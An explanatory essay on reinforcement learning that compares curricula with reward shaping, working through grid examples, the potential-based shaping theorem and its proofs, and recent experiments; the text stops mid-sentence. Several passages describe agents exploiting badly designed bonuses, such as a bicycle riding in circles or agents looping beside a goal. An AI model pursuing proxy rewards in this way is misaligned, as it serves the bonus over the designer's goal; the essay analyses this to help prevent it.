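# Whether Curricula Leave the Final Objective Intact, Compared with Reward Shaping

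## What a curriculum changes and what reward shaping changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward that best captures the goal is often too rare to learn from. For example, a robot rewarded only when it stands on top of a box may never receive any reward. Two common remedies are reward shaping, which adds bonuses for partial progress, and a curriculum, which leaves the reward unchanged but starts the agent on easier situations.

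Shaping bonuses can backfire because an agent may get more reward by collecting them than by reaching the goal. A 1999 theorem describes a class of bonuses that cannot cause this problem. Curricula have no theorem of the same standing. Whether they need one depends on what they are meant to leave intact, though many people would say they don't because the reward is unchanged.

### A small task in full

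The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a start distribution, a reward function R and a discount rate γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

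In a four-by-four grid, the state is the cell the agent occupies. The actions are north, south, east and west. Each action always moves the agent one cell in that direction, except that a move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Each episode (one run of the task) begins in the bottom-left corner, so the start distribution puts all its probability on that cell. The reward R is 1 for the move that enters the top-right corner, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount rate is 0.9.

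The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every earlier move. The shortest route takes six moves and returns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while an eight-move route returns about 0.48. The shorter route is better here only because of the discount. With γ = 1, every route that reaches the goal would return 1.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. For a policy that always walks a shortest route, the cell beside the goal has value 1 and the start cell has value 0.59. Going north from the start has a Q-value of 0.59, and going west has 0.53, because the agent hits the wall and wastes a move. An agent that has the Q-values of the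 best policy can act perfectly by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each cell.

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return on a stated task and distribution. Skalse and colleagues write a policy's score as J(π), the average of V over the start distribution. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020), the standard survey of the field, leaves the start distribution out of its definition of an MDP, as many definitions do. The omission matters here, though it is harmless for most purposes, because a curriculum that changes only the start would seem to change nothing. The start distribution also determines in which states an optimal policy must act well. For example, a policy that follows a shortest route from the bottom-left corner still scores 0.59 and is still optimal, even if it would bump into the wall forever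 in some cell that the route never crosses.

The grid has a sparse reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a setting where the only nonzero reward comes on reaching a goal state, where the episode ends. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, 20 lead from the start to the goal, so an agent that moves at random takes a shortest route about once in 205 episodes. Until it reaches the goal by some route, it receives only zeros, and a near miss earns the same reward as a walk in the wrong direction.

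Random wandering eventually reaches the goal on so small a grid, but it is less reliable on larger tasks. Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from the returns of trials run with the current policy. Without a curriculum, PPO succeeded on a few runs of their simplest maze. It never succeeded on any other task, whether a harder maze, a four-legged robot climbing a box or an arm moving a ring from one peg to another.

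### The two interventions on the grid

Shaping replaces R by R + F, where F is a bonus that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes this as learning on a second MDP that differs from the original only in its reward. On the grid, let F be 0.1 for every move that brings the agent nearer to the goal. Half of all random first moves now receive a bonus. The shortest route collects six bonuses on top of the final reward, which raises its return from 0.59 to 1.06.

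Reward shaping adds a bonus to the reward, so the agent maximises a different quantity, in which the original goal is not distinguished from the guidance. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against putting guidance into the reward for this reason. Its example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and finds a way to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that bonuses of the form F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a number called its potential, cannot change which policies are optimal.

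A curriculum keeps R and changes something else, such as where episodes start. If the first episodes begin in the cell beside the goal, a random first move succeeds one time in four. Once the agent learns to reach the goal from there, episodes begin two cells away, then three, until they begin in the bottom-left corner. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) automated this with a method that finds new starts by taking short random walks outward from the goal, and keeps those from which the current policy succeeds sometimes but not always.

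A curriculum can also change the dynamics. Suppose the real floor is slippery, as in Klassen's grid world, where a move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. The agent could learn on a dry floor first. The curriculum can also change the task variant, starting with a two-by-two grid. Under all of these changes, the agent still gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and no reward for anything else.

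The target task is the task the finished policy should do well on, with its true reward and its true distribution of situations. Source tasks are easier versions of it. The training distribution is how often each situation or variant occurs in training at a given moment. The handover is the point at which a curriculum stops altering the task and trains only on the target task.

When a curriculum moves the goal, whether it keeps R depends on how the reward is written. Pfammatter and colleagues vary both the start and the goal, with starts that spread out from the real goal and practice goals that spread out from the real start. They describe the reward as unchanged, which is true on their terms because the policy receives the goal as an input and the reward is always 1 for each step spent at the current goal. If the reward were written as a function of position alone, it would change at every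 stage. Narvekar and colleagues survey changes to the reward and changes to the start and end states under a single heading.

The terms are used loosely in other ways too. Narvekar and colleagues allow the tasks in a curriculum to differ from the target in any respect, including reward, and note that animal trainers call such a sequence "shaping". *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) studies a two-stage "reward curriculum" for robots, in which the schedule changes the reward itself. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) makes a distinction that is more useful here, between methods that modify task configurations or initial states and methods that hold the environment constant and adapt extra rewards. The claim that curricula are safe because the reward stays the same makes sense only if "curriculum" means a schedule that changes start states, dynamics or task variants but not the rule that assigns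 reward.

### The argument from handover

Let c stand for everything that a curriculum may vary (the start cell, the slipperiness of the floor, the size of the grid), and let G(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in situation c. Let μ be the target distribution over situations and pₖ the training distribution at stage k. The target objective and the training objective are then

J(π) = E[G(π, c)], with c drawn from μ

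Jₖ(π) = E[G(π, c)], with c drawn from pₖ

Pfammatter and colleagues write their method this way for pairs of starts and goals, and *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for task variants in general. The two lines have the same expression inside the brackets and differ only in their weights.

When a curriculum reaches handover, pₖ becomes μ, so Jₖ becomes the same function as J and no proof is needed that the same policies maximise both. Reward shaping has no such handover unless somebody removes the bonus. The agent otherwise trains on R + F to the end, so shaping needs a theorem to show that the policies that maximise the shaped objective also maximise J.

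Before handover, the learner is optimising a different objective from the final one, and the difference can be large. In the first stage on the grid, every episode begins in the cell just west of the goal. The policy "always go east" earns the maximum return of 1 there, so it is optimal for that stage. From the real start, the same policy moves along the bottom row into the corner and stays there, earning a return of 0. If training stopped at that stage, the policy would be useless even though the reward function had not changed. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the same failure, a policy left "optimized for an intermediate objective", among the risks of reward schedules, and recommends measuring performance on the final task throughout training. The same advice applies to curricula.

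Some curricula never return to the original start distribution. Florensa and colleagues call that return "desirable but not required", because a policy that is optimal under one start distribution is optimal under any other that covers the same starts. On the grid, for example, a single policy can take a shortest route from every cell, however often each cell comes up. This reasoning requires that the policy class (the set of policies that the learner's table or network can represent) contain one policy that is best from every start. It also applies only to changes in the start distribution. If the variants differ in a hidden parameter, a fact that affects reward or dynamics and that the agent cannot determine from what it has observed, the best action can depend on how common each variant is.

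### What "the same" could mean

People who say that a method leaves the objective intact may mean any of three claims, and even on sixteen cells, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

One way to leave the final objective intact is to keep the same optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance, and it doesn't constrain how the remaining policies compare.

A stronger claim is that the ranking of all policies stays the same. This implies that the optimal policies stay the same, but the converse is false. Suppose that half of the target episodes begin in the bottom-left corner and half in the bottom-right corner, which is three moves from the goal. One policy takes a shortest route from the left corner but never reaches the goal from the right. Another does the reverse. On the target distribution they score about 0.30 and 0.41, so the second policy is better.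 If a curriculum instead starts nine in ten episodes on the left, the scores become 0.53 and 0.08, and the first policy is better. A policy that takes a shortest route from both corners is optimal under either distribution. The ranking matters in practice because learners have imperfect policies for nearly all of training, and many never reach an optimal one. Work on shaping also moves between the two claims. Ng and colleagues stated their theorem for optimal policies, while *Decoupling Task and Behavior* says that potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of policies.

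The last claim, that training arrives at the same policy, does not follow from the other two. The grid has 20 shortest routes from the bottom-left corner, all with a return of 0.59, so the objective does not favour any of them. Which one the agent ends up taking depends on how it learned. A curriculum can influence this because each stage normally begins with the policy that the previous stage produced. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (2025) defines a curriculum step as a transition from one policy to the next, with states, actions, dynamics and reward all held fixed. The argument from handover establishes what the learner maximises from that point on, but not where it starts from. Training can therefore still be path dependent, meaning that the final policy depends on the order and content of earlier training even though the final task is identical.

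A learner can also settle on a policy that is not optimal. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a model simple enough to solve by hand. The agent outputs one number and is rewarded for landing near a target value, minus an effort penalty that grows with the square of the number. Without the penalty, if the reward is sparse, meaning that it falls away sharply around the target, learning time grows exponentially with the agent's starting distance from the target. By their formula, starting five target-widths away rather than three makes learning several hundred times slower. If the reward instead gives useful feedback at any distance, the same change makes learning only about a tenth slower. With the effort penalty, the sparse version can have two peaks, one at the target and one near zero effort,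 which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting". An agent that starts on the wrong slope climbs to the lower peak and stays there, even though its reward function and true optimum are the same as those of an agent that succeeds.

In that model, a good curriculum steers the agent away from quitting. Curricula and reward shaping are both meant to lead training to a different policy than plain training would have reached. The worry is that a method that can move a learner away from a bad policy may also be able to lead it to a bad policy.

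## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on safe bonuses

In one of the best-known early experiments with reward shaping, the shaping led the agent to a bad policy. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

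On each lap, the agent earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. The learning algorithm had worked, since circling was a good policy for the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had written. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, later changed the physics instead of the reward.

### The loop in numbers

Klassen reduces the mistake to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of -1, the move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal gives a total reward of 97.

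Adding a bonus of 3 for every step forward along the row, and nothing for a step back, makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth -1. A loop of one step forward and one step back therefore gains 1 and leaves the bicycle where it started. Riding straight to the goal now returns 106, but making one loop on the way returns 107, and two loops return 108. Another loop always increases the return, so the agent never has a reason to reach the goal.

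Taking the bonus back when the agent retreats fixes this. The four positions get potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal gets a potential of 0. The bonus for each move is the new potential minus the old one. (Klassen counts up from 0 to 9, which gives the same differences.) A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3.

| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for a step forward | Difference in potential |
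|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first position to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the potentials, the loop reduces the total reward by 2, as it did without any bonus, and each step forward still earns an immediate bonus.

A one-sided bonus is not always harmful, so the mistake is easy to miss. On the four-by-four grid, a bonus of 0.1 for every move nearer to the goal leaves the shortest routes optimal. With a bonus of 0.3 and the discount of 0.9, an agent in the cell beside the goal gets 1.3 for entering it but about 1.42 for stepping away and back forever. The best policy is to walk up to the goal and step back and forth beside it. To choose a safe bonus, a designer would have to check every loop in the task, and in most tasks nobody knows them all.

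### The theorem and two proofs

Ng and colleagues showed that no such check is necessary if the bonus is a difference in potential. For any potential Φ, let the bonus for moving from state s to state s' be

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal for the reward R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. This holds even if the potential is a poor guess about which states are good, or just random numbers, though a bad potential can slow learning.

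The first proof adds up the bonuses over an episode. Suppose that the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Each bonus counts for less the later it comes, so their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum, and for an episode of N moves it comes to

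γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all the states in between cancel out. If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, that term goes to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change because it depends only on the starting state.

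Suppose the potential of each cell in the grid is −0.1 times its distance from the goal in moves, so the start has −0.6 and the goal has 0. The six moves of a shortest route earn bonuses of 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, which come to 0.6 after discounting. An agent that walks into the wall at the start earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.6 = 0.06, even though it has not moved. If it does so forever, its discounted bonuses also come to 0.6. The bonuses therefore raise the return by 0.6 in each case, from 0.59 to 1.19 for the shortest route, from 0.48 to 1.08 for an eight-move route, and from 0 to 0.60 for walking into the wall forever.

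The second proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, works on single states and doesn't need whole episodes. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the values one step later. If Q* stands for the Q-values of an optimal policy, then

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

where the maximum is over the next action a' and the expectation E is over the next state s'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again:

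Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the bonus F. Writing Q̂ for Q* − Φ turns the line into

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a')]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With a discount below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. (Without a discount, the state in which episodes end needs separate treatment.) In any state, shaping shifts the values of all actions by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. At the start of the grid, the distance potential raises the Q-value of north from 0.59 to 1.19 and that of west from 0.53 to 1.13.

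The same equation suggests using the value of s under an optimal policy as the potential Φ(s). Every state of the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero. On the grid, the agent would receive 0 for going north from the start and −0.06 for going west, so it could learn from the next reward which move was wrong. Knowing this potential exactly would mean having already solved the task, but an estimate may help. For the slippery grid, Klassen gives an estimate that Ng and colleagues used in their experiments: minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, the chance that a move goes as intended.

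### The ranking of all policies

Neither proof depends on the policy being optimal. The telescoping argument applies to any sequence of states, so for every policy

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V is the policy's value function under R and V' is its value function under R + F. Averaging over the start distribution gives

J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The last term is the same for every policy, so potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best on the shaped reward also falls 0.01 short on the true reward.

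This matters for learners that cannot represent an optimal policy. In any policy class, the best policy under R + F is also the best under R, because shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's score. A curriculum does not guarantee this while its training distribution differs from the target. In the two-corner example, changing how often each start came up reversed the ranking of two imperfect policies, whereas a potential-based bonus would leave the gap between them unchanged.

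The guarantee also holds throughout training, so this kind of shaping needs no handover. Whether training stops after ten episodes or ten million, the agent has been maximising an objective that ranks policies exactly as the true one does. But a curriculum that stops before handover can leave the agent with a policy like "always go east".

### Why other bonuses are unsafe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any bonus that is not a difference in potential may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

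The idea is easiest to see without discounting. If a bonus is not a difference in potential, it must add up to different totals along two routes between the same two states. (If the total were the same along every route, the total collected from some fixed state would be a potential.) In the bicycle row, going forward once collects 3, while going forward, back and forward again collects 6 and ends in the same place. In a task where two such routes are the only options and the true reward is higher by 1 on the 3-point route, the shaped agent takes the other route, gaining 3 more in bonuses and losing 1 in true reward. A designer who knows neither the dynamics nor the reward cannot rule out that task.

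By the converse, then, every non-potential bonus fails in some task, but it may still be harmless in the task at hand. The grid bonus of 0.1 is an example. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another for tasks that never end. There, a bonus does not change the policy if its expected value is the same for every state and action. But a designer has to work out such a bonus for particular transition probabilities, whereas a difference in potential works for all of them.

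More recently, Skalse and colleagues characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has safe bonuses that the usual potential-based methods cannot produce. Their own method starts from an arbitrary bonus and adjusts it only where the bonus would change which actions are best. This requires knowing which actions are best. In practice the method relies on the agent's current value estimates, so its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

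### Where the sum fails to cancel

The telescoping sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state, and the theorem holds only if this term vanishes. In the mathematical model, an agent that has reached the goal stays there forever and receives γΦ − Φ on every step, and these bonuses together cancel the term exactly. Real training usually ends the episode at the goal, so the agent never receives them.

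Grześ shows the damage with two goals. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so the agent should prefer the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second has 10, the shaped rewards for entering them from a state of potential zero are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the wrong goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every discount factor in use is higher than that.

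A single goal can cause trouble too. If the grid's goal had a potential of −2, the final move would bring a reward of 1 and a leftover of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, for a total of −0.8, so the agent would do better never to reach the goal.

Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. Leaving out the bonus for the final move is not enough, because unequal potentials in the states just before the goals can cause the same error. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. If time runs out while the agent is in the middle of the grid, that cell's potential must count as zero for that episode, but the cell keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

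Another condition concerns potentials that change during training, as they do when a program learns them from data. The original theorem assumes a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that Φ may change if the bonus uses the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time of arrival at s and t' the time of arrival at s'. Suppose, without discounting, that a state has potential 5 when the agent arrives. The agent receives 5 on entering and must give back 5 on leaving, even if the potential has since risen to 7. If it gave back 7 instead, it would lose 2 on every visit and learn to avoid that state for no good reason. When the agent gives back the amount it received, the sum telescopes as before and leaves only the potential of the first state at the start of the episode. The potential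 need not converge, and Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with random potentials that kept changing throughout training. They also showed that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, cannot be reproduced by setting the agent's initial Q-values.

### Turning arbitrary advice into potentials

Potentials are an awkward way to give advice because an expert may know that turning right is usually a good idea without being able to put a number on every state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to convert any advice reward, written R†, into a potential automatically.

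In their method, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), alongside its ordinary Q-values, using the expert's advice with its sign reversed, −R†(s, a), as the reward. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies the Bellman equation Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')]. Rearranging this shows that the agent's bonus, γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), which has the potential-based form, equals the expert's advice R†(s, a) on average.

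Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom-right corner and advice that gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes, as it found a loop that kept earning the bonus. An agent that received the converted bonus learned faster than one without advice. They stated that the conversion could not change the optimal policy as long as Φ started at zero.

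Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in that claim. An ordinary potential shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. A potential that depends on the action shifts them by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. Harutyunyan and colleagues added back the initial value of Φ, which was zero, so they made no correction. That value is correct only for the first state and action the agent visits. At any later time t, the shift is the current value, Φₜ(s, a).

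The conversion was meant to combine two properties that are incompatible. If the converted bonus equals the advice on average, an agent that simply maximises its shaped return is maximising R + R†, the same sum that led to the bicycle riding in circles. The equality holds only once Φ has settled, which may be why the agent on the 20-by-20 grid did well in a short run.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" that gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with the converted bonus did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. When they added back the current Φ, the agent found the optimal policy. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Φ kept growing more negative during training, so the amount added back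 was more negative than the amounts used in earlier bonuses, which discouraged the recommended moves.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from R and uses the advice only to help choose actions, giving it a weight that falls to zero before training ends. PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad advice and learned faster with the good advice. Like a curriculum, PIES is safe because the guidance stops and the agent finishes training on the original problem. It therefore needs enough training after that point to unlearn any bad behavior the advice caused.

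### The theorem in current training systems

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the classical guarantee covers potentials that do not change over time, and whether it holds in a modern system depends on the rest of the training pipeline. The components to check include replay buffers and reward normalisation. Bahrpeyma regards the relation between how fast a bonus changes and how stably the agent learns as unresolved.

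The telescoping sum shows why such components matter. A replay buffer stores old experience so that the agent can train on it again. If the potential has since changed, the agent may learn from an arrival bonus under the old potential and a departure bonus under the new one, which no longer cancel. Normalisation rescales rewards to a convenient range. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but a crude version that clips rewards to between −1 and 1 is not. In the bicycle row, it would turn the +2 for a step forward into +1 and the −4 for a step back into −1, so the loop's total reward would be 0 instead of −2.

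Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem describes only the objective and does not determine which policy the agent learns. This is easiest to see with several agents, where the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ describes a game in which two agents can either take a safe reward of 9 or try to coordinate for 10, at the risk of −10 if their moves do not match. Both outcomes are equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko point out that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria in such games but can change which one the agents reach.

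A single agent can also fail to benefit from a bonus that is provably safe. Forbes and colleagues tested several optimality-preserving methods, including PIES, on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards. They applied the methods to an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and is known to change the optimal policy. The older methods made the bonus safe but hindered learning so much that none of the resulting agents outperformed one trained on the unsafe bonus.

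## Grid navigation past lava, with the same optimum and different learning

A potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it changes the rewards the agent learns from, so it can speed up or slow down learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for one common learning rule, the bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent with different Q-values.

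### Bonuses as starting values

The rule is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', it computes an error:

error = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

It then adds a fraction of this error, called the learning rate, to its old estimate.

Two Q-learners train on the four-by-four grid. The first receives bonuses from the distance potential Φ(s), which is −0.1 times the distance from s to the goal, and its table starts at zero. The second receives no bonuses, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s, so all four actions start at −0.6 in the start cell and −0.5 in the cell to the north.

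Both agents go north, and the true reward is 0. The first agent gets a bonus of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.6 = 0.15, and since its table holds only zeros, its error is 0.15. The second agent's error is 0.9 × (−0.5) − (−0.6), which is also 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first agent's estimate rises from 0 to 0.075 and the second's from −0.6 to −0.525. The two estimates still differ by 0.6.

Wiewiora proves by induction that this continues. Suppose that the second table has so far equalled the first plus Φ. The second agent's next error is then

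r + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s') is the same for every next action, it can move outside the maximum:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

This is the first agent's error, including the bonus. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the gap between them is still Φ after the update. The gap was Φ before the first step, so it stays Φ throughout training.

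The proof assumes that both agents have the same experiences, so they must choose actions in the same way. They do if the choice depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of them leaves the differences unchanged. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. Examples are the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, and the ε-greedy policy, which does the same except for an occasional random move.

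A fixed potential is therefore a set of first guesses, which the agent corrects with experience. Bad guesses can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent has to find a goal, the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the Q-values start too low. The time grows only polynomially if they start high enough and moves have predictable results.

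*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-action example to show how starting values can decide what the agent ends up doing. The left action gives a reward of 0.1 and the right action gives 1. A greedy agent whose values start at zero picks one at random. If it picks left, its value for left rises above zero, and it goes left forever.

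Suppose that the episode ends after one action and that the state has a potential of 2. Both actions receive a bonus of −2, so the bonus doesn't change which is better. But if the agent tries left first, the value of left falls below zero, so it tries right next. After a few more trials it settles on right. The bonus ensures that the agent learns the optimal policy, which it might not learn otherwise, without changing which policy is optimal.

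Even an ideal potential can fail if the learner's starting values are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* used the true optimal value of each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so optimal moves earned zero and all other moves earned less. A Q-learner converged quickly when its values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. When values start at −1, the value of a poor move can still rise above those of untried moves, so the agent keeps repeating it. When they start at 1, every move turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times.

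For this reason, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the shaping theorem "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". A bad potential can slow learning by any amount. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko report in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* that agents guided by a partly wrong plan sometimes did worse than agents that ignored the plan. According to Bahrpeyma, the theory of when shaping helps is much less developed than the theory of when it is safe, and covers only particular constructions.

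### Where the equivalence stops

Shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's starting values only if the potential is fixed. Devlin and Kudenko show that if the potential changes during training, a single Q-learner differs only temporarily from one with altered starting values, provided the usual conditions for convergence hold. They also show that the difference can last when there are several agents.

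It also fails for rules that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. Suppose an agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to their Q-values. With values of 1 and 2, the agent picks the better action two times in three. If a potential adds 10 to both, the agent picks the better action only 12 times in 23.

The largest gap between the proof and current practice concerns neural networks. A table has a separate entry for each state and action, and each entry keeps its starting value until the agent tries that action in that state. A network computes all its outputs from shared parameters, so training on one state also changes the values of others. Rashid and colleagues started ten networks with high outputs and trained them on the same few data points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely, and many were no longer high. A designer therefore cannot rely on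 a network's starting values to last, whereas the agent keeps receiving shaping bonuses on every step.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of training a humanoid robot to run, observes that the choice of network and the method of exploration can also keep an agent from reaching the true optimum in a reasonable time. For such learners, the effect of a potential has to be tested by experiment.

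### 160 runs past walls and lava

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports such an experiment, using PPO on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both tasks, the agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A barrier with a single opening crosses the grid, and the layout changes every episode. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for the steps used.

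The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells. The theorem still holds, because the bonuses telescope along any path, however the agent chooses its moves. Grześ requires the potential to be set to zero at a time-out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not do this, but after 324 steps the discount reduces the leftover to about 4% of the potential.

They compared three main conditions, which differed only in the training reward:

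- no bonus at all
- a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls and lava
- a potential based on the length of the shortest open path to the goal

Both potentials equal −1 at the start and rise towards 0 near the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did 160 runs in all, including some further variants, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, view and reward. They fixed the measures and statistical tests for each experiment before running it, and tested every agent on the true reward, without bonuses.

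In the LavaCrossing results, average success is the success rate averaged over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

| Potential | Average success, 7×7 view | Average success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
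| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest-path | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% | 43% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views. The evidence was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests) but stronger with the narrow one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to average success but more than doubled early deaths.

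The unshaped agents' behaviour helps to explain why the shortest path worked better as a potential. After about 100,000 steps, these agents seldom died and instead ran out of time. In 88% of the episodes that timed out, they had never got past the lava. They struggled to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential rises along the route through it, whereas the straight-line potential often rises towards the lava. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed the shortest-path potential from the full map, including parts that the agent could not see, and a designer may not have that information in practice.

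On SimpleCrossing with the wide view, unshaped agents already averaged 0.89, so no potential could improve on them much. With the narrow view, the straight-line potential lowered average success from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). This bonus meets the theorem's condition, apart from a small leftover when an episode times out, yet it made learning reliably slower.

### Why a step into lava can earn a bonus

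The deaths follow from the rule that an episode must end with a potential of zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar work this out for an agent halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5. If the agent steps into lava, the potential goes from −0.5 to 0, and the bonus is

0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5

The best possible step towards the goal raises the potential only to about −0.38, for a bonus of

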